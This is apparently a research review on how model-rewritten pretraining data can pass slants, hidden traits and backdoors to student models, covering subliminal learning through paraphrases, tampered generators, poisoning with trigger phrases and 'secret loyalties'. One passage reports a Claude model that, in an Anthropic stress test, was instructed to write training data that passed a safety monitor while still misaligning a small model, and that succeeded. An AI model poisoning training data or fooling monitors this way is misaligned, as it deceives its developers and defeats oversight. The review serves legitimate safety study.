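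One source text is the caption of a postcard showing the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people "hanging from trees", and the parent explains that lynching is a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The change of attitude is deliberate, and most readers would welcome it. But the caption doesn't mention trees, and the generator seems to have added them from the usual image of a lynching.

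Immediately after pretraining, the student went along with 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a student trained on ordinary data. The full recipe had other ingredients too, including model-written refusals, moral lessons and warning tags on harmful text. To separate them, Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time and measured compliance after post-training and a further round of fine-tuning on math problems:

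| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Rewriting the pages therefore lowered compliance by about 5 points compared with raw text, and by about 10 compared with leaving harmful pages out. The student scored about the same on standard benchmarks as a student trained on raw text, so those benchmarks did not detect the change.

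### False facts that did not take

Rewriting has been less successful at implanting false facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) mainly studied filtering. They removed text related to biological weapons (about 8% of the pretraining documents) and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. This part of the work used no synthetic text, and the tests measured knowledge rather than attitudes. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and still resisted learning it when fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

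O'Brien and colleagues then tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and the other with drastic changes, and mixed the rewrites into the last stage of pretraining. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and the filtered models often did better on the test of dangerous knowledge after training on the false papers. They suspect that familiarity with biological language helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions, and that the false papers, rewritten one by one, didn't form a coherent set of beliefs.

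The second explanation matters for slant because errors that differ from one rewrite to the next partly cancel, whereas a slanted generator would repeat the same error. The experiment did not test a consistent error, so its failure is only weak evidence that rewrites can't spread a false belief.

### How the effect grows with the share of slanted text

None of these experiments varies the synthetic share over several levels while keeping everything else fixed. The closest ones also vary the timing, and their results don't fit a simple rule. In Tice and colleagues' base models, 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training had more effect than eleven times as many spread throughout it. Minder and colleagues compared models that learned from the same reflections early or late, and found that only early exposure changed the model's priorities. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts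 designed to get around a model's refusals, late exposure was enough.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' questions closely resemble their documents, so recent exposure should help, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas require the model to apply its values to something new. The two results are also closer after post-training, because Tice and colleagues then got their lowest rate of misaligned choices from documents added throughout.

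More rewritten text doesn't always produce a larger effect, either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the *Safety Pretraining* data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Models without the data, or not yet given it, saw only safe pages. With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, although they had seen less rewritten text than the model that got it from the start. The model that saw only safe pages was the least safe.

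In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the synthetic share on the subject itself was well above 1%. Their filter removed 46.5 billion of the 500 billion web tokens as AI-related, so in the main stage of pretraining the share was about

qₖ = 5 / (5 + 46.5) ≈ 10%

The filter was broad, so the synthetic share of text about how AI systems behave was probably higher still. In a rephrased corpus, the synthetic share on a subject could be 30% or more, but each rewrite would shift the attitude much less than a document written to display it. If only the product qₖ × bₖ mattered, a shift of 0.2 in half a corpus would have the same effect as a shift of 1 in a tenth of it. No experiment has tested whether students respond that way, and the failure of the *Huckleberry Finn* stories is a reason to doubt it.

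### What post-training removes

Tice and colleagues post-trained every model the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, from which the model learned to prefer the better one. Adding documents about good behavior throughout earlier training had opened a gap of 35.5 points with the baseline, and 28.6 points of it remained after post-training. When those documents were added only in midtraining, about half the gap remained. When documents about bad behavior were added late, about a quarter of the gap remained. That is roughly 6 points, or only about two standard errors, and the experiment had one training run per condition.

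The difference makes sense because post-training also pushes toward good behavior, so it reinforces documents about well-behaved AI and counteracts those about badly behaved AI. But this doesn't explain why the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it. That would fit the poor results from safe-only data, and it means that slanted text can produce an assistant with the opposite slant.

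Developers don't usually train a model to be fair about nuclear power, so post-training might reduce a slant on that subject less than it reduces a tendency to deceive. But post-training removed most of the differences that Tice and colleagues had found in personality tests, even though their post-training data didn't target those differences either.

Sometimes post-training only hides the effect of pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, every model refused nearly all harmful requests after safety tuning. After fine-tuning on math problems, compliance with harmful requests rose to 38.8% for the model pretrained on raw text but only 8.4% for the model pretrained with the full recipe.

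The effect can also depend on how closely post-training matches the earlier text. Minder and colleagues' model made better choices in the dilemmas when its post-training conversations had the same style and values as the reflections, but it lost most of that advantage with ordinary conversations. Raising the share of safety examples in the matching conversations from 0% to 60% hardly changed the result. Further training on chemistry teaching material weakened the values, but the model that had them from the start kept its lead. These results fit the phi-4 report's argument that a model is more likely to use what it learned from text resembling a chat. They also suggest that a slant could last longer when the same generator writes both the pretraining text and the post-training conversations.

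Post-training can add its own slant. In the data for OLMo 3, an open model, Ceron and colleagues found about 1.7 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in pretraining, but 6.3 in the first stage of post-training. The model's stances already leaned the same way before post-training.

These tests leave out much of current training practice. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Some developers now use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining.

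### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained matched student models on the same sources rewritten by different generators and then compared the students' attitudes. Niklaus and colleagues and DatologyAI came close when they compared generators, but they measured only benchmark scores. Adding questions about contested subjects would have taken little extra work, and might also have detected subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a generator's trait from text that doesn't mention it.

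However, a negative result from student models as small as Niklaus and colleagues' would be only weak evidence against an effect. Even with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, more than Niklaus and colleagues used, Minder and colleagues' reflections improved choices in the dilemmas by only about 2 points, compared with 18 in the larger run. Based on the smaller run alone, the reflections would have seemed to do almost nothing to those choices.

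Training larger students takes a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, so two generators with three random seeds each would need around 120,000. A smaller experiment could take one existing model and continue its pretraining separately on a billion tokens from each generator. That would be enough to test whether two generators can slant a student in different directions, but it would probably overstate the size of the effect, since text seen late in training changed Tice and colleagues' base models the most.

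## Traits passed on by faithful paraphrases

The experiments so far used text that expresses an attitude, so a careful reader could in principle find it. In subliminal learning, a student can pick up a preference from its generator through text that doesn't express it, including paraphrases on unrelated subjects that pass strict fidelity tests. The shift d between source and rewrite can then be zero on every page while the student's attitude still changes, so even a paired comparison would miss it. But researchers have shown this only in fine-tuning, and the effect is much stronger when the generator and student are the same model, which they usually aren't in pretraining.

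### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) telling it that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any response that referred to the trait and fine-tuned the same model, without the owl prompt, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model, or student, chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Computer code and worked math solutions also passed on preferences. Students also began to behave badly when trained on number sequences from generators that had been fine-tuned to behave badly in general.

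Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random parameters. Their explanation is that training on a generator's outputs pulls a student toward the generator if both began as the same model (summarized in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

Let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs changes when each parameter changes, measured at the shared starting point. Suppose the generator's parameters differ from that point by a small amount G, so that its outputs differ by about JG. The student begins at the starting point and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the generator's. With step size η, its parameters change by

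S = η JᵀJG

Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

G · S = η |JG|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the generator. The calculation doesn't depend on what the text is about, so even a list of numbers can pass on a trait. If the student starts from other parameters, it has a different J, and the product can be positive or negative.

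This covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular preference. It also doesn't strictly apply to a generator whose preference for owls comes from a prompt, because that generator has the same parameters as the student.

### Dolphins and microscopes

Paraphrases resemble a rephrased corpus much more closely than number sequences do. Gisler and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. In some runs they gave it a system prompt expressing a love of dolphins, eagles, owls, wolves or elephants, and in a control run they gave it no system prompt. They told the model to paraphrase faithfully and described it as "a lens, not a filter".

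Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the fidelity of every paraphrase from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower. They also discarded paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". When a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored samples from the dolphin and eagle runs, it rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. These checks are more demanding than the embedding similarity that corpus builders usually measure.

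Gisler and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases for ten passes and asked it 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each. The table compares each student with a control student fine-tuned on the unprompted generator's paraphrases.

| Animal in the generator's prompt | Gain over the control student | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | below 0.001 |
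| Eagle | 11.1 points | below 0.001 |
| Owl | 3.6 points | 0.131 |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | 0.026 |

The estimated effect for owls is larger than those for elephants and wolves, but it varied too much between questions to rule out chance, so it is usually counted as no effect. The wolf result is also borderline, given that five animals were tested.

The p-values also reflect only variation between questions, because each condition had only one student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in other models that the random seed used to generate the data influenced the effect much more than the training seed did. A second batch of dolphin paraphrases might therefore have given a noticeably different figure from 19.1.

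### Sentences hostile to the animal

Gisler and colleagues also tried source sentences that contradicted the generator's preference. They had the dolphin-prompted generator paraphrase 1,000 hostile sentences about dolphins (one calls a dolphin's bloated appearance "aesthetically displeasing") and did the same for eagles. The fidelity filter rejected many more of these paraphrases, but the accepted ones passed on the preference about as well as paraphrases of neutral sentences, with gains of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

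The control students show that constantly mentioning dolphins isn't enough to pass on a preference for them. After training on hostile paraphrases from the unprompted generator, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before any training. For eagles, the rate was 13.5% after training and 14.0% before.

But those figures also weaken the claim that contradicting a preference doesn't stop a student from acquiring it. Thousands of insults about dolphins didn't make the control student like dolphins any less, so the hostile content seems to have had almost no effect either way. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that text with more directly stated opinions might block the preference more effectively. The content of the documents about AI behavior in the previous section did change attitudes, so a corpus with enough such content might well outweigh a subliminal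 effect.

A more mundane explanation is that some slant got past the filters. The second judge caught a few cases, such as a paraphrase that changed dolphins "competing violently" for mates to dolphins "passionately vying" for them. Gisler and colleagues counted seven such changes for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked, which would be about 30 in the 10,000 used for training. That is very few for an 18-point gain, and such changes can't account for the sentences about microscopes.

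The word counts for the unrelated sentences faintly suggest a warmer tone. The dolphin-prompted generator used "enjoy" eight times and "your" 21 times, while the control used "enjoy" once and "your" twice. With thousands of words to compare, some gaps like these will arise by chance, and a student couldn't learn which animal to prefer from a friendlier tone. Still, no human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, and Gisler and colleagues say they can't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning.

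### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Token entanglement is one possible explanation for how a sentence about microscopes could carry a preference for dolphins. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens using a few thousand dimensions, so some tokens have to overlap, and raising the probability of one also raises the probability of those it overlaps with. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that "owl" is entangled with "087" in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They propose that a generator prompted to love owls writes "087" slightly more often, and that a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

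The link can be strong. When Zur and colleagues used a system prompt saying that the model loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. But entanglement doesn't explain everything. Entangled tokens usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues generated new data from GPT-4.1 nano without any token whose probability was below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% but was still about 28%.

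*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. A generator's favorite digit passed to student models through number sequences. Removing the overlap, or entanglement, between that digit and other numbers inside the model reduced the transfer to zero, while removing a random direction made no difference. However, the transfer was small even before the removal, and the paper does not claim that entanglement transmits most of a typical preference.

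Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal in divergence tokens, the points in a text where generators with different preferences would choose different next tokens. In an invented example, a dolphin-prompted generator might write that barriers "guide" traffic where an eagle-prompted one would write "direct", with the rest of the sentence identical. Nief and colleagues report that hiding these tokens from the student during training eliminated the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, report that transfer persisted when Schrodi and colleagues trained only on tokens that were not entangled. Schrodi and colleagues' evidence comes from number sequences, and Gisler and colleagues did not test whether divergence tokens explain their own result.

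### One direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning to write "guide" should make a student like dolphins. Blank and colleagues propose an answer. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to the activations, pushes the model toward some behavior. They measured the one that corresponds to a system prompt as an average difference,

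v = average of [h(text, trait prompt) − h(text, neutral prompt)]

where h stands for the activations and the average runs over many texts. They calculated a second vector from the difference between the student and the original model. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the generator's.

Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vector causes the effect. Number sequences from a model with v added and no system prompt passed on the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed v from the generator's activations, the effect nearly vanished. Replacing the student's activations along the learned direction with the original model's removed more than half of the preference. Something else must account for the rest, and the researchers don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

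They repeated these tests on paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to love tigers and told to rewrite Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, while preserving the meaning. The student model trained on the paraphrases also came to prefer tigers, and again a single vector could largely produce or remove the preference.

The best available explanation of how a faithful paraphrase can carry a trait is that the system prompt shifts the generator's activations in roughly the same direction on every sentence. This slightly affects which synonym or sentence structure the generator produces, and like a slant, the effect adds up over 10,000 examples. In this account, the student can imitate those choices by shifting its own activations the same way, which also changes its answer when someone asks about its favorite animal.

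The account also helps to explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the students tended to pick up the preferences that a steering vector could produce directly. Neither steering nor subliminal learning worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. For peacocks, steering worked, but the student learned the preference only when two passes over the data were increased to ten. Developers often repeat synthetic text, as Microsoft did for phi-4, so a test with one or two passes could underestimate the effect.

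### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nief and colleagues give strong reason to doubt that any of this applies to pretraining. Most of the open-model experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the model's original ones fixed. Pretraining adjusts all the parameters. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three open models.

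The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Training without the markers that separate turns in a chat removed the effect, and web pages and their rewrites don't normally have these markers. Gisler and colleagues also trained their students with the paraphrasing instruction before every paraphrase, whereas a rephrased corpus usually contains only the rewrites.

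But "artifact" is too strong. Tang and colleagues observed transfer while training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a very small model with no chat training. Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues generally used about 10,000 examples, so their failures may partly reflect a shortage of data, which is hardly a problem in pretraining. No one outside OpenAI can say whether Gisler and colleagues' result depends on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

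Text can also carry a trait that a student trained on it fails to pick up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the generator's preference from number sequences that had no effect on the student under standard training. They could then get the student to pick up the preference by changing how it learned, for example by training only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers.

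### A generator from another family

Blank and colleagues' account predicts weak transfer between different models, since the same direction means different things in different models. They found that steering OLMo 3 toward a trait made it worse at predicting number sequences generated by a Qwen model with that trait. Tang and colleagues measured transfer directly in thousands of fine-tuning runs on number sequences. They counted the students whose preference ended up stronger than every control student's, then calculated the typical gain among those students.

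| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
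| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested. But it makes a very large difference. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models also tended to come from long training that damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would notice. (Deliberate poisoning has carried preferences between model families through ordinary prose, though the text kept some associations with the trait.)

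All these students had finished pretraining before they saw the generator's text. Tang and colleagues' tests on partly trained models suggest that a student trained from scratch, which starts with random parameters, would at first pick up traits poorly. They fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M saved at various points in its pretraining. With the generator fixed at a late stage, students saved later in pretraining generally picked up more of the preference. In a related experiment, where students learned from the generator's probabilities rather than its text, a student saved after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps acquired almost nothing. If this holds for larger models, rewrites used near the end of pretraining are more likely to pass on a trait than rewrites used at the start.

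### Which pipelines come closest

The rephrasing pipelines described earlier mostly don't match the setup of these experiments. In WRAP, Nemotron-CC and phi-1, the generator and the student were separate models. If a developer used its own previous model as the generator, the two would be closer in design, but a new model trained from fresh random parameters still wouldn't share the generator's starting point.

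Among announced plans, Musk's plan to retrain Grok on a corpus rewritten by Grok comes closest to meeting the shared-model condition. It would meet the condition if xAI continued training from Grok's existing parameters, but not if xAI trained a new model from scratch.

The generator must also have a trait that the student lacks. When unprompted GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased text for a copy of itself, the copy's preferences barely changed. Corpus builders don't prompt their generators to love dolphins, so any difference must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from post-training. The condition would therefore be met if a developer continued pretraining a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on text rewritten by its own chat version. Training the base version of Qwen3-8B on Gold and colleagues' German corpus would meet it, since the chat version wrote the rewrites. The base model could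 then acquire some of the chat model's attitudes from pages unrelated to them, although nobody appears to have tested this.

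## Deliberate slant: experiments with tampered generators

Someone can also plant a trait in a generator deliberately. Researchers have tested whether planted traits pass to a student model by tampering with a generator or its training data, then training the student on the generator's output. In one large test almost nothing reached the student, while in others the student showed the planted attitude at least as often as the generator did. Much of the difference comes from how often the subject of that attitude comes up in the generator's writing.

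### Who could slant a corpus

Inside a company, the person who writes the rephrasing prompt can slant the data most easily. One extra sentence in the prompt would affect every page, and the persona experiments with encyclopedia articles showed how far an instruction alone can shift framing. But the prompt stays in the pipeline's code, where colleagues can read it.

Choosing the generator leaves less of a trace. Different model families slant summaries of political news in different directions, but models trained on their output can get nearly the same benchmark scores. An employee could therefore pick a generator for its slant and give an ordinary technical reason. Someone with access to the generator's weights (its trained parameters) could also fine-tune it on slanted examples and put it back under the same name, and the prompt would show no sign of the change.

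Many builders use a generator that another organization trained, as WRAP did with Mistral-7B and Gold and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. The generator's developer, and anyone who can influence the developer's data, could therefore slant the rewritten text. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, point to the vendors who supply fine-tuning examples. These vendors often hire large numbers of remote contractors, and an adversary could pay a few of them to submit slanted answers. A reviewer who noticed one would have trouble proving intent, because a mildly biased answer can look like a personal preference.

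People who post on the web are further upstream still. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers can get text into pretraining corpora through public discussion features on other people's websites. They also developed a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and curation. Rephrasing might help such text survive, because a rewrite can turn a clumsy post into prose that quality filters rate highly.

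Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, worry that someone might slant data to give a model "secret loyalties", where it covertly advances a particular actor's interests. None of these studies reports finding a real corpus that someone had slanted in secret.

### Ordinary poisoning rarely spreads

The most reassuring result comes from *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). They considered a developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data, and a second developer who uses that model to write training data. To imitate the first developer, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples of which 2% were poisoned. Depending on the run, the poisoned examples praised Donald Trump, gave a false value for the mathematical constant e, or recommended OpenAI as the best technology company. They then had the model answer ordinary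 requests from public fine-tuning datasets and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

They report that under 0.1% of the answers did, though their detailed results show about 0.2% in two settings and 1.1% in a third. Even 1.1% is low for a model that reproduced the planted falsehood in 84% of direct tests. They got similar results with backdoors, hidden behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary backdoor attacks put their content into at most 0.45% of the generated answers.

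To find out why, Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million requests for ones related to the planted subjects. Depending on the subject and the dataset, between 0.00% and 0.24% were related. If p is the share of requests that touch the subject, and a is the chance that the generator shows the slant when they do, then the share of slanted answers is about

p × a

When p, the share of requests that touch the slanted topic, is 0.24%, at most 0.24% of the generated answers can carry the slant, unless it leaks into answers about other things. The attacker can raise a, the rate at which the generator shows the slant on that topic, by poisoning more of the generator's training data, but p depends on the second developer's choice of requests. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not make the generated data more dangerous.

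Poisoning designed to spread did far better, and in one setting it reached 88% of the generated answers.

### A generator that reads every page on a subject

The situation is different for rephrasing, although this is inference, because Liang and colleagues tested answers to requests, not rewrites of documents. In a rephrasing pipeline, the builder gives the generator a large part of the web, including most of the pages about any given subject, so an attacker doesn't need to influence what the generator reads. A slant on nuclear power could appear whenever the generator rewrote a page about nuclear power.

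Take the earlier example of a billion rewritten documents, of which a million are about nuclear power, and suppose that someone has tampered with the generator so that it slants 70% of those. The share of the whole corpus that is slanted is

0.001 × 0.7 = 0.07%

Liang and colleagues call generated data with less than 0.1% planted content "quite clean", and this corpus would meet that standard. Yet it would contain 700,000 slanted documents, and seven out of ten rewrites about nuclear power in a student's training data would be slanted. So the low percentages in their study are partly another case of an average hiding a narrow slant. Their reassurance holds best for small sets of generated answers, because at a rate of 0.24%, a set of 5,000 requests would include only about a dozen on the planted subject.

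Textbook-style generation falls somewhere in between. A builder who starts from a list of topics, as Microsoft did for phi-1.5, might leave out nuclear power, and then the slant would rarely appear. If the list includes nuclear power, the generator writes the whole passage without a source text to limit the slant.

The weak point in this reasoning is the value of *a*. A model that praises a politician when asked for its opinion may still paraphrase a critical article faithfully, and a study of answers to questions can't show how faithfully it paraphrases.

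Chaudhari and colleagues studied a task closer to rewriting, summarizing product reviews, along with other tasks. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 10,000 examples, including 25 review summaries that contained an advertisement for a fictional company. The model then advertised the company in 69.4% of its review summaries, and a 2-billion-parameter student model trained on its outputs did so in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned the company on other tasks, and both scored about the same as untampered models on a general knowledge test.

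Chaudhari and colleagues describe the rise from 69.4% to 76.9% as amplification, but the figures varied by 7 to 10 points across three runs, so the two models may not really differ. A second version of the attack, which poisoned examples from many tasks, provides better evidence of amplification. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the advertisement appeared in 5.6% of the generator's outputs and 33.4% of the student's.

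Much more of the poisoning reached the student than in Liang and colleagues' tests, probably because the student's training data covered the poisoned task thoroughly. Review summaries made up a tenth of that data, whereas at most 0.24% of requests touched Liang and colleagues' planted subjects. The experiment resembles rephrasing in this respect, but an advertisement is a crude addition that anyone comparing a summary with its review would notice. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested some subtler slants. In one attack, which they report worked too, the models suggested a meat dish to go with a recipe when nothing in the original called for one.

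A tampered generator may be able to bias a student model on a subject without writing about that subject. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, had a misaligned model write fiction, code and other harmless-looking text, then filtered the results. Student models fine-tuned on this text picked up specific social biases while largely keeping their general abilities. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which a Claude model was instructed to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. The Claude model succeeded after enough attempts.

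### Across model families and through a paraphrase

In the experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed only weakly between different models. Draganov and colleagues got much stronger transfer. They instructed generators to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had them write short answers to everyday requests. They then filtered out open references to the favored subject, fine-tuned students from several model families on what was left, and asked each student to name its favorite religion, leader or country.

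The planted attitude transferred from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several open models, but its strength was hard to predict. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers after training on the Reagan data, but Catholicism in only 12% after training on the Catholicism data. Gemma 4 named them in 6% and 38%, respectively. The same models never named either one after training on answers from a generator without the planted attitude.

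Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn the same associations between wording and subjects because they all learn from similar text. Some answers in the United Kingdom data support this. One lists "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party, and another uses "Oh, love" to console a grieving friend. Both sound British without mentioning Britain. Most of the effect remained after a model that had been told about the attack removed answers like these, so they can't fully explain it. Still, part of what passes between model families seems to be a very faint slant in the ordinary sense, which a reader could in principle find.

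The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1-mini, paraphrase every answer before training. This resembles an honest builder rephrasing text that someone else has slanted. Averaged over the four subjects for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, students named the favored subject in about 36% of answers after paraphrasing, compared with about 58% when only a random tenth of the data was removed instead. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too harsh for a drop of more than a third, but paraphrasing was unreliable. The rate fell from 33% to 8% for Stalin in GPT-4.1 but rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom in the smaller model. Each of these figures comes from only 50 questions, so some of the variation is noise.

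Students trained on answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a story, named the favored subject more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for students trained on answers to moderately open-ended requests. If the same is true of pretraining text, a tampered generator could slant a student more through textbook-style passages, where it supplies most of the content, than through close paraphrases.

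### Share or count

The effect of slanted text may depend on its share of the training data or on the number of slanted documents. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, a thousand slanted documents would be a negligible share, but they might still be enough to have an effect if only the number matters.

In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the outcome depended on the share of affected answers rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 affected answers with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, since both mixtures were 40% affected.

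Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the opposite in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used more text for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

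The two results can be reconciled, at least roughly, by measuring the share within a subject and not across the whole corpus. (This is an interpretation that neither study tested.) Let n be the number of affected documents on subject k, and m the number of unaffected ones on the same subject. The affected share is then

qₖ = n / (n + m)

A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so m is zero and qₖ is 100% however large the corpus grows, and the model reads nothing about the trigger that contradicts the poisoned documents. A larger crawl does bring in more unslanted pages about nuclear power, so m grows and a fixed number of slanted pages makes up a smaller share of the pages on that subject. In Draganov and colleagues' mixtures, the clean examples answered the same kinds of requests as the affected ones, so they could presumably dilute the effect in the same way.

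The share within the subject can't be the only thing that matters, because 100 documents were too few for Souly and colleagues even with no competing text. A model seems to need some minimum number of examples before it learns the association. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting fine-tuning data with similar clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, with the largest effect at intermediate shares.

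In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) directly varied the share of false statements within a subject, although they studied facts rather than attitudes. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 facts, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. A set fraction of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer, such as that Marseille is the capital of France.

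| Share of statements with the wrong answer | How often models preferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% |

This is close to proportional, with each additional 10 percentage points of false statements adding about 6 points to the rate of wrong preferences. That is the expected pattern if the effect of slanted text follows the product qₖ × bₖ from the discussion of mixing in raw text, with the strength of the slant held fixed. But the corpus contained only the 52 facts, and the models had already finished their original pretraining. Every run also used the same total amount of text, so the number of false statements rose with their share, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

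A tampered generator could produce a large number of slanted documents and make them a large share of the text on a subject. In the nuclear example, it produces 700,000 slanted documents. If rewrites make up 30% of the student's text about nuclear power and 70% of them are slanted, then slanted rewrites make up 21% of that text, a share between those in the first two rows of the table. An outsider who plants 250 web pages could not match either figure on a subject that thousands of other people write about.

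### What carries over to pretraining

No published study appears to have tampered with a generator, used it to rephrase a web corpus and then pretrained a student on the result. The experiments on spreading a slant through generated text all used fine-tuning, and they probably overstate the effect for several reasons. Draganov and colleagues' main datasets consisted entirely of affected answers, while pretraining corpora mix rewrites with raw text. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training weakens what the student has learned. When Souly and colleagues continued training one of their poisoned models on clean text alone, a backdoor that had worked nearly every time slowly weakened.

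A student model that has already been trained has also learned what Catholicism is and how British people talk. If a slant passes between model families through such associations, a student that starts from random parameters has to learn them before it can pick up the slant from hints in the data.

Other differences could make the effect stronger in pretraining than in these experiments. Slanted rewrites in a pretraining corpus would be spread throughout training, so the student wouldn't have a long period of training on clean data before post-training. A builder might also train on the synthetic text many times, as Microsoft did for phi-4. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 52,000 answers, far fewer than the million rewrites about nuclear power in the earlier example.

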